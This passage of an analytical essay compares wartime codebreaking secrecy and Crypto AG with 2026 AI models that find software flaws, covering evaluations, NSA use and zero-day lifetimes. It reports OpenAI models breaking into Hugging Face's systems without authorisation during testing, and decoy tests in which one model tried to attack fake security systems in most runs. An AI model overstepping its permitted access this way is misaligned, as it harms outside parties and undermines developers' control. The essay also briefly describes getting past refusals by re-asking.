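The historian Jason Dymydiuk attributes the operation's survival after these disclosures to a combination of political pressures on the customers, their limited resources, and the brilliance of the people working for the agencies inside the firm. Widman showed that brilliance when he kept Argentina as a customer after the Falklands War. The explanation is convincing for the 1980s but less so after 1995, when Widman had left and good encryption was becoming cheap. By then some customers may have stayed mostly because they had already bought the machines and trained their clerks.

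According to the CIA history, Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia suspended or cancelled contracts with Crypto AG after the publicity of the 1990s. Iran, which had held Bühler for nine months, soon started buying again.

The press reports also gave customers no proof they could check. To act on the *Baltimore Sun*'s reporting, a foreign ministry would have had to replace all its equipment on the word of former employees, while the company confidently denied the claims and offered a discount.

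### Grimes's model of how fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He designed it to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. Each person who knows has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of leaks. The chance *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

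L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

His lowest value for *p* is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people who know. For 10,000 people, that means 0.040 expected leaks a year, or 1.16 over the 29 years from 1945 to 1974, which gives a 69 per cent chance of exposure. If we assume that 300 people knew about Crypto AG at any given time during the 48 years from 1970 to 2018, the chance is about 6 per cent.

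These calculations assume that the group stays the same size. Grimes's original paper also covered shrinking groups, but it mistakenly multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate at the end. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed this out within three days. If 10,000 people know a secret for ten years and then only 1,000 do, the original formula gives a 33 per cent chance of exposure after ten years and 4 per cent after eleven. This is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again.

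Grimes (2016) fixed this about a month later in *Correction* by adding up the rate year by year, which gives 33 per cent after eleven years as well. The correction changes the estimate for Ultra very little. If the staff were 25 on average in 1945, about 90 per cent of them would still be alive in 1974 at the death rates in Grimes's paper, and the chance of exposure would fall from 69 to about 67 per cent.

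The formula has another flaw that the correction left in place. It uses a probability as a yearly rate, so the rate can never exceed one, though a real rate could. Even if the whole world knew a secret, the formula would give it a 37 per cent chance of lasting the first year. The results for very large groups depend on whether the formula is applied by year or by week. The 2016 paper, which counts in years, finds that a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts in weeks and finds that a secret shared by 887,000 such employees would reach it in 45 weeks. The larger number of people explains very little of that difference. But for 10,000 people, the flaw changes the answer by less than one percentage point.

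### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
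| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The third value is about sixty times the first, and using it raises the 6 per cent for Crypto AG to 97 per cent. Another commenter on the journal's website, Martin Robbins, objected that three such different cases could not give a general leak rate. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

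Using the lowest figure makes sense when testing whether NASA could have faked the moon landings, because it favours the conspirators. It is much less suitable for predicting how long a real secret will last.

Grimes's way of counting people causes another problem. His figure of 30,000 for the PRISM case is the NSA's entire staff, though he acknowledges that far fewer knew about the programme. If only 3,000 knew, each was ten times as likely to leak as his estimate implies. The 300 people in the Crypto AG calculation are meant to be only those who knew, so the higher rate applies to them, which raises the chance of exposure from 6 to 44 per cent. The lower rate is fairer for Bletchley, because the figure of 10,000 also counts the whole staff.

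### What happened compared with the model

Ultra's survival until 1974 is consistent with the model. A 69 per cent chance of exposure leaves a 31 per cent chance of survival, so Bletchley's staff didn't have to be unusually discreet. The result also depends on what counts as exposure. Under Grimes's strict rule that any sufficient leak ends a secret, one could argue that Ultra came out in 1945 or 1967.

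Crypto AG fits the model less well. The model gives about a 3 per cent chance of exposure by March 1994, when Bühler went on television. But Bühler was an employee who had not been told the secret and worked out part of it after his arrest, with help from Frutiger. Grimes's formula deliberately leaves out discoveries by people outside the conspiracy. Hiding a company's purpose from its own staff limits how many people can betray it, but still leaves many employees well placed to become suspicious.

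The formula also counts people but not documents, although documents exposed much of the Crypto AG secret. Bamford used Friedman's letters, the *Baltimore Sun* had the minutes from Motorola, and the journalists of 2020 had two official histories. Hagelin had good reason to want nothing in writing. The agencies could pay or threaten an employee to keep quiet, but to suppress a letter they had to find every copy.

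### The secrets missing from the sample

Researchers can study only the old secrets that came out. Grimes admits that this may make his estimated leak rate too high, though he thinks his other cautious choices more than offset it.

The bias can be large. Suppose many operations each have a 2 per cent chance of exposure every year, so they stay secret for 50 years on average. After 30 years, about 45 per cent will have been exposed. A historian who studies only those will find that they stayed secret for 14 years on average, and may conclude that governments are bad at keeping secrets.

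Choosing Ultra, Venona and Crypto AG creates a bias in the other direction, because they are famous partly for lasting so long and producing so much. Historians are unlikely to write a book about a broken cipher that its user replaced after three months, and the codebreakers may have kept few records of it. These cases show that large groups can keep a secret for decades, but we can't infer from them how often groups succeed.

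At least one relevant secret is still not public. Crypto Museum lists Crypto AG, Omnisec and "one more company", which it doesn't identify, as cipher companies that Western intelligence owned.

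## AI systems that find software flaws: what leads exist and how secret they have been

The CIA sold Crypto AG's business in 2018. In 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them. Unlike Crypto AG's owners, both companies told the public what they had while it was still new.

### What a lead consists of

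These systems are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text and computer code. They can read a program's code, identify places where it might fail, and run the program to check. A company with a better model than its rivals has an advantage until one of them matches it.

Computing power can partly make up for a weaker model. Suppose one model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at a simulated break-in, and a rival's model succeeds in 20 per cent. Ten attempts by the better model have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. The weaker model needs sixteen attempts to reach the same chance, so a rival with 60 per cent more computing power would do as well. This assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences, though a real target might notice them.

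The flaws a model has already found are a separate advantage, one that can outlast a company's lead in models. A company that has collected a thousand zero-days still has them after a rival builds an equally good model. It loses each one only when someone patches it, though the rival may find and use some of the same flaws.

Intruders who use a flaw to enter a network can create another way in and so keep their access after the original flaw is patched. A lead of a few weeks in AI models could therefore give its holder access for years, depending on what the holder did in those weeks.

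### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic does not state in the system card when the model first became able to find and exploit zero-days.

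The public learned of the model six weeks later, on 7 April, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. These are the company's claims, but maintainers patched the flaws it published as examples, so at least those flaws were real.

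For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string of characters calculated from the text. It is impractical to reconstruct a detailed report from its hash, but anyone who later sees the report can repeat the calculation and get the same string. Anthropic could therefore prove afterwards what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

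It decided not to release the model generally. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Press reports usually gave a total of about 40. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so a good number of outsiders knew about it before the public did.

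Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic deliberately gave up part of its lead. It reported flaws to maintainers, so neither it nor anyone else could use them for long. The company kept the better model and controlled who could run it.

Those controls gradually loosened. In June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The company said that Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk cybersecurity work, and that Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. On 6 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access that security teams could apply for.

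### How quickly OpenAI caught up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

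The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

When Anthropic announced the model, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release one with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same network attack in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of the smaller exercises.

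OpenAI had nearly matched the model Anthropic announced in April, but Anthropic had already improved that model without releasing a new one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5's figure was now three. That difference could be luck, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before.

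AISI couldn't use its smaller tasks to measure the gap between the two models, because both had become too good at them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

The length of Anthropic's lead is unknown. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 65 days before a test of GPT-5.5 was published. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before then, which would make the lead shorter, but Mythos Preview may have had its abilities before 24 February, which would make it longer.

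### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in the company's own safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

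OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). During one test on recently published browser flaws, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. The company planned to release the model soon but to limit its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

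| | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ability first appears inside the company | Unknown | Unknown |
| First internal use | 24 February | Unknown |
| Announcement | 7 April | 7 August as a possibility, 1 September as a finding |
| Rival's match | 30 April, by GPT-5.5, on most tests | Unknown |

OpenAI told the public about Astra very soon after concluding that the model had passed the threshold, but it hasn't said when the model first did so. Training was under way by July, when the company paused parts of it after an incident. A developer that put off the tests would have no such finding to announce.

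Astra may not have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. It was the first model OpenAI had called Critical, but the company compared it mainly with its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview in terms close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, and it had since released a successor. The two companies use different labels, so the date a model was labeled is poor evidence of which company reached that level of capability first.

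### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access works only while the companies doing so are the only ones with such models. An open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set in training, are public, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Its developer can't monitor users, block them or withdraw the model.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from the smaller tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as models released in February. On the simulated networks, it only matched a model from November 2025.

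The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the smaller tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that hadn't been among the best in cybersecurity even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on that network was therefore more than seven months, outside the range in AISI's headline estimate. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

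A delay of a few months matters because the leading models improve fast. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, when the leading model can handle ten-hour tasks, a model three weeks behind can handle nine-hour tasks. A model four months behind would manage tasks of about five and a half hours, and one seven months behind about three and a half.

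Open-weight models are also cheap to use. A full attempt at the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older Anthropic models. The safeguards were only a minor obstacle, as V4-Pro sometimes refused a task and AISI just asked again.

It was premature in June for Uren (2026) to argue, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. AISI had made its comparisons with models from before Mythos Preview, and it warned that they did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If the same lag held, an open-weight model as good as the April version of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

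These lags are the times between public releases. If a developer uses a model privately for six weeks before announcing it, the developer's lead is six weeks longer than the measured lag.

### Reported use by intelligence agencies

The first report that an intelligence agency was using Mythos Preview appeared on 19 April. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), two unnamed sources said that the NSA had the model, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios did not learn how the NSA was using the model, but other organisations were mostly using it to scan their own systems for flaws. The NSA's British counterparts had said they had access through AISI. The next day, Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

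The *Financial Times* later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the newspaper also reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency and that the model could be used to enter networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

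Other outlets repeated the claim in stronger or weaker forms. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says the agency is apparently using the model for offensive purposes. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says it is only beginning to explore such use, after trying the model on its own systems and then looking for flaws in Microsoft's. All three accounts rely on the *Financial Times* for the claim of offensive use, so they don't confirm one another.

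General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, briefed Senator Mark Warner on Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner then quoted him as saying that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". *The Economist* printed the quotation in an article on 14 June, and about a week later people on social media were claiming that the model had hacked the NSA. On 21 June the article's author publicly said this was false, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. The break-ins had happened in an authorised test, in which the testers combined Mythos with other tools. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which follows an Associated Press report, also describes a controlled exercise.

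There is therefore fairly good evidence that the NSA had access to Mythos, but weaker evidence that it used the model offensively. None of these reports names a foreign network that the agency entered using Mythos.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit flaws. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* calls this the first reported case of leading models breaching an outside company's defences during a developer's internal test.

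OpenAI disclosed what had happened on 21 July. It had not authorised the attack, which gave outsiders evidence of what the unreleased model could do before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the attack, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the break-in and Astra's test results as separate developments.

The company later built a test of whether the same thing might happen again. It gave models extremely hard tasks and set up decoys, fake security systems that a model could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still make no attempts in a hundred tests, and a developer may run many thousands of such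 tasks.

So a company that wanted to hide a model like this would have to keep the model, as well as its staff, from revealing that it exists. The company could cut the model off from the internet, but the model would then be harder to use against anyone.

### Announced and concealed leads

The leads from Mythos Preview and Astra were announced, but access to the models was restricted. Rivals and possible targets knew that the models existed and roughly what they could do, so they could patch their systems faster or try to build an equivalent. They usually didn't know which unpatched flaws the models had found.

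An intelligence agency can therefore have a secret lead from a publicly known model. Officials in Beijing and Tehran can read in the news that the NSA has Mythos, but they can't tell which of their systems, if any, the agency has found a way into.

A fully concealed lead would hide the model as well. The nearest documented case is the period from 24 February to 7 April, when Anthropic and then its partners knew about Mythos Preview and the public did not. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws the model found. If it had done so secretly, GPT-5.5 would still have appeared within weeks, and Anthropic would have lost much of its advantage in models. But GPT-5.5's release would not have revealed that Anthropic already had a similar model, or which systems it had entered.

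Independent tests are little help in finding a secret model, because AISI can test only the models it has access to. In 2026 the public learned about new AI abilities mainly because developers chose to announce them, and once because models attacked another company. If a government had built a comparable model, kept it under control and told nobody, neither the tests nor these disclosures would have revealed it.

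## Where the comparison with codebreaking holds and where it fails

Nobody has yet watched a fully concealed AI lead run its course, so anyone who wants to predict one has to argue from older cases such as Ultra. The argument runs like this:

1. Governments kept codebreaking leads secret for years.
2. A lead in finding software flaws resembles those leads in the features that let them last.
3. A lead in finding software flaws could therefore stay secret for years too.

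The history supports the opening claim, although these cases are famous partly because they lasted. The argument therefore depends on the resemblance.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, came close to making this argument in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power*. He thought a state with a model like Mythos would probably use it for espionage, and that a government that wanted to attack "would want this kept quiet so that people don't go looking for it". The host, Jordan Schneider, compared Mythos with the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and with the "happy times" of 1942, when U-boats sank many ships off the American coast. Everyone knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, and the U-boats' victims knew they were under attack, so these comparisons fit a lead that rivals know about and are trying to match, like Anthropic's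 in April 2026, better than a secret one.

### Breaking in leaves evidence

A British operator who intercepted German Morse messages left nothing in Germany for an investigator to find. An intruder has to run commands on the target's computers, which may record them. Those records can expose him later, because once someone publishes the flaw he used, defenders can search old logs for signs of it.

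An intruder's risk of being noticed grows with the number of networks he enters. If he is inside 200 networks and each has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing him in a year, he has only a 13 per cent chance of going unnoticed in all of them that year. A wartime listening station could have copied signals from 200 more transmitters without any extra risk of being noticed.

On the other hand, a careful intruder can stay hidden for a long time. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argued on the same podcast that AI may help intruders most after they have broken in, by finding new ways to blend in with a network's normal activity. But an intruder still risks discovery both when he collects information and when someone acts on it, while the codebreakers risked it only when commanders acted on a decrypt.

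### The holder runs the same software

Britain could keep Enigma's weaknesses secret without endangering its own messages, because its forces did not use Enigma. But a government that keeps a Windows flaw secret leaves its own hospitals and banks open to attack by anyone else who finds it.

It is hard to use a lead for attack and defence at once when both sides run the same program, because the repair that protects an American power company also closes the way into a foreign one. Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* would have had Mythos used both to secure American infrastructure and against adversaries. American officials use the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it. Crypto AG's owners had an easier choice, since they could sell strong machines to some governments and weak ones to others, whereas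 a software company normally sends everyone the same update.

The overlap isn't complete, however. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS expects that states with enough computing power could search on demand for flaws in the particular software a target uses. A flaw in a records system that only one foreign ministry runs would expose nobody else, and few other people would be looking for it. A lead based on such flaws would be much more like the one gained by breaking Enigma.

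### Repairs are fast for some targets and slow for others

Germany would have had to replace tens of thousands of machines to get rid of Enigma, whereas a browser maker can repair most copies of its program in days. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites figures from Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. Mythos had identified 271 bugs for a single release. A spy agency that had been stockpiling Firefox flaws could have lost many of them that month, even if nobody suspected the agency had them.

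Pesoli and colleagues conclude that cheap bug-finding will make secret flaws less important and fast repair more important. They also warn against assuming that every bug gives an attacker access. In 2024 a broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working iPhone attack, because such an attack must be reliable and hard to detect, and may require combining several flaws. The thousands of flaws Anthropic announced therefore do not amount to thousands of working attacks.

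Many flaws also stay unpatched after someone has found them. *The 'Mythos Moment'* cites Anthropic's admission that developers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos found. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, in which only 15 per cent installed patches at least monthly. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that organisations take an average of 243 days to patch a flaw.

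Even against a target that patches slowly, the holder of a secret flaw soon loses its lead once the maker releases a patch, because others can study the patch to find the flaw. According to IAPS, the average time from disclosure to a confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026, and Healey puts it at three hours. The original holder can still get in, but so can criminals, and their attacks may draw investigators who also discover the holder.

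### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The best figures from before AI was used to search for flaws come from a 2017 analysis of a private collection of zero-days by RAND, an American research organisation. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the share of flaws that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the rate as under 1 per cent for ninety days, 5.7 per cent for one year, and 40 per cent over the whole life of the collection.

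At that rate a single flaw is fairly safe, but a stock of them is not. If 50 flaws each have an independent 5.7 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of losing none in a year is

0.943⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

A holder of 50 flaws would expect to lose about three and keep the rest. This is better than the codebreakers' position with a single cipher, provided that the lost flaws don't lead investigators to the others. But the losses may not be independent, because a new way of searching could expose twenty similar flaws in the same week.

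Many flaws probably ended in ways other than collisions, such as an upgrade that removed the faulty code. Collisions at a steady 5.7 per cent a year would give an average life of about 17 years, but RAND's average life expectancy was 6.9. According to Infowarrior's *Rand*, which reproduces the key findings, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. A constant yearly risk with an average life of 6.9 years would put those points at about 2.0 and 9.6 years, so the flaws behaved roughly as if each had a 13 per cent chance of ending every year, regardless of its age.

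RAND's collection may have been unusual. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a zero-day seller named Brown put the average life of a zero-day closer to one year, with a maximum of three. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes that RAND explained the low collision rate partly by attackers and defenders looking for different flaws with different techniques. That explanation is weaker if both sides now use similar AI models. The rate also leaves out anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret. According to Resilient Cyber, Google's security researchers have since concluded that attackers used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown flaw.

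In 2026 the developers of Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read, saw many more collisions. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau, a long-standing maintainer posting as wtarreau (2026), wrote that reports to the project's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, he said, two people would report the same bug, which had never happened before. The project's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, warns that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

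Many of those people were running the same tools on the same public code, which made them more likely to find the same things. Windows is a harder test because its source code isn't public. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models the December 2025 version of twelve core Windows components, with no hints about where to look. They then tested each finding on the September 2026 version.

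Their results show roughly what would have happened to a government that had those models nine months early and stockpiled the flaws it found. Of the 64 most serious flaws, Microsoft's ordinary updates had fixed 48 by September and blocked the demonstration attacks for another six. RAND's collision rate would predict the loss of about three of the 64 in nine months, and its life expectancy for such flaws would predict the loss of about seven.

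The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat. Kim and colleagues counted a flaw once for each model that found it, and a few models may have seen the repairs in their training data. Widely available models could also find these flaws, and a government with a much better model would find some that those models missed. But the serious findings disappeared faster than the minor ones, which is bad for the holder because the serious flaws are the useful ones. RAND found no such pattern, as The Intercept (2017) reported.

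Other results from the same experiment favor someone keeping flaws secret. The models found 70 distinct flaws that were still open in September, but more than one model found only 16 of them. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model reported an open flaw, another model had already looked at the faulty code and reported nothing there. Together, the models found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft had repaired since December. However, the 70 open flaws had survived nine months of other people's searches, so they were probably harder to find than average. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) adds a tiny sample. Its agents found three flaws in browser engines beyond those they were looking for, and one was a duplicate.

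The Linux and Windows results are consistent if collisions depend mostly on how many searchers have good enough tools. A flaw that only the leading model can find is fairly safe from rediscovery until other models catch up. After that, it may last only as long as flaws in Linux do.

Catching up may not take long. According to Aspen Digital, XBOW, a company that automates security testing, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 would have been "the next Mythos" if it had come out six months earlier. Some people doubt that Mythos was far ahead even at the start. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. But reproducing an example is easier than finding the flaw first, because the searcher already knows there is something to find.

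### Can the holder keep finding new flaws?

The best reason to expect an AI lead to last is that the holder can replace the flaws it can no longer use. When the Germans added two rotors to Enigma, the Poles had a method but not enough machines. A holder with a good model and plenty of computers could search for new flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examined 48 propositions about cyber conflict, including that superiority is fleeting and that capabilities can be rapidly regenerated. Both can be true if individual flaws disappear quickly but the ability to find more lasts.

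Flaws may get harder to find as the easy ones are found. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* makes this argument and concludes that an early start would help defenders against attackers who get good models later. The experiment on Windows gives mixed evidence for this. Kim and colleagues let every model write up to three million tokens, or pieces of text, on each component. Grok 4.7, the weaker model, was running out of flaws it could find, with 18 in the first million tokens, six in the second and one in the third. The stronger GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and then 43, so it showed no sign of running out.

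AI searches for software flaws can also destroy leads that governments already have. Steve Blank predicts in *Anthropic Mythos* that intelligence services will lose sources as companies find and repair flaws the services have used for years. That seems likely. He also claims that some of the flaws Mythos found were attacks built by governments, but he offers no evidence, and an old programming error looks the same whether or not a spy has used it.

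### Companies are bad at hiding models

Unlike Bletchley Park, an AI company has customers and wants to sell them its best model. It also wants to publish research about the model and attract staff, who may later join a rival. It can also reveal secrets by mistake. According to *The Zero-Day Monster*, the public first heard of Mythos in late March 2026, about a month after Anthropic began using it, because the company had misconfigured a website system and exposed internal documents.

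Crypto AG was a company too, and it hid its owners for decades. But it was hiding a weakness in a product it sold openly. A company with a secret model would have to give up selling the model and still pay for the computers, unless a government paid instead.

An agency can avoid those costs by secretly using a model the company has already announced, but it can lose access for other reasons. Healey treats a brief federal shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a warning about depending on capricious politics.

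### A short lead favours early use

Axelrod and Iliev's timing model shows what a holder should do if its lead may soon disappear. The table gives the value of the lead at three levels of persistence, using the earlier example with stakes from 1 to 6 and stealth of 0.5. The middle level, 0.87, corresponds to RAND's estimate that zero-day exploits last 6.9 years on average.

| Use the lead when stakes are at least | Persistence 0.95 | Persistence 0.87 | Persistence 0.6 |
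|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Cutting persistence from 0.95 to 0.6 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. The holder should use the lead at every opportunity once persistence falls below about 0.67, an average life of roughly two and a half years. The flaws RAND studied lasted long enough to be worth saving for bigger occasions, but if flaws last about a year, as Brown believed, they are not worth saving.

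The result doesn't depend much on the other numbers. The best threshold still falls from 4 to 2 if an attack is so conspicuous that stealth is only 0.2, and from 16 to 2 if the stakes can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32.

Finding new flaws makes the lead more valuable but does not make waiting worthwhile again. If persistence is 0.6, stealth is 0.5, and the holder has an 80 per cent chance of replacing whatever it loses, it recovers from four-fifths of the losses that would otherwise end the lead. This raises effective stealth to 0.9 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and effective persistence to 0.92 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8). The lead is then worth 18.4 instead of 6.4, but the holder should still use it every time.

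For a spy agency, early use would mean entering many networks quickly, copying what it can and creating other ways to get back in. The model leaves out retaliation and harm to bystanders, so it isn't enough to judge whether a government should do this. But it suggests that a government with a short AI lead would be more tempted to hurry than the British were with Ultra.

### Which precedent fits which lead

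Venona is the best precedent for stolen data. Moscow could change its ciphers but could not take back telegrams that had already been intercepted, just as a ministry can repair its servers but can't take back files that an intruder has copied. An agency that stole files for a few weeks could study them for years. But a ministry with good logs may be able to tell which files were copied and change its plans, whereas Moscow had to work out which telegrams the Americans could read.

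A fixed stock of flaws is more like the weather codebook that British sailors took from *U-559*, which was extremely useful for a few months, until the Germans issued a new edition. A holder who can keep finding flaws is more like Bletchley Park. The model and the computers correspond to the codebreakers' methods and bombes, and each new flaw to another day's key. The comparison fails mainly because other people are also looking for the flaws. Researchers all over the world report flaws in Windows to Microsoft, while Germany received no such stream of reports about Enigma.

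Crypto AG is the precedent for a compromised supplier. An AI model that is better at finding flaws doesn't by itself give its holder access to a supplier's products. The holder still has to break into the supplier or own it. An intruder who succeeds can reach all of the supplier's customers through an ordinary update and weaken the next version as well. But if anyone discovers the compromise, every customer can be warned, as Crypto AG's customers could have been.

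Healey raises a possibility that resembles Crypto AG even more closely, although he doesn't make the comparison. Countries that can't build their own AI defences may have to let American or Chinese companies protect their networks. Such a company could see a great deal of what happens on them, and its home government might ask it to share that information. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the Soviet Union and China refused Crypto AG's machines on suspicion alone, and governments could refuse foreign AI protection for the same reason.

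Codebreaking is a poor guide to attacks that hit everyone at once. Healey prefers to compare the near future with the computer worms of about 2003. One worm, SQL Slammer, scanned more than 90 per cent of the internet within ten minutes, and the investment bank where he worked went offline for a week. The people who released such worms didn't need to hide, because so many computers had the same flaws. Healey expects AI to bring back similar disruption while defenders struggle to fix flaws fast enough. He still thinks deception will matter most in long espionage campaigns against well-defended targets, where Ultra and Crypto AG remain more useful comparisons.
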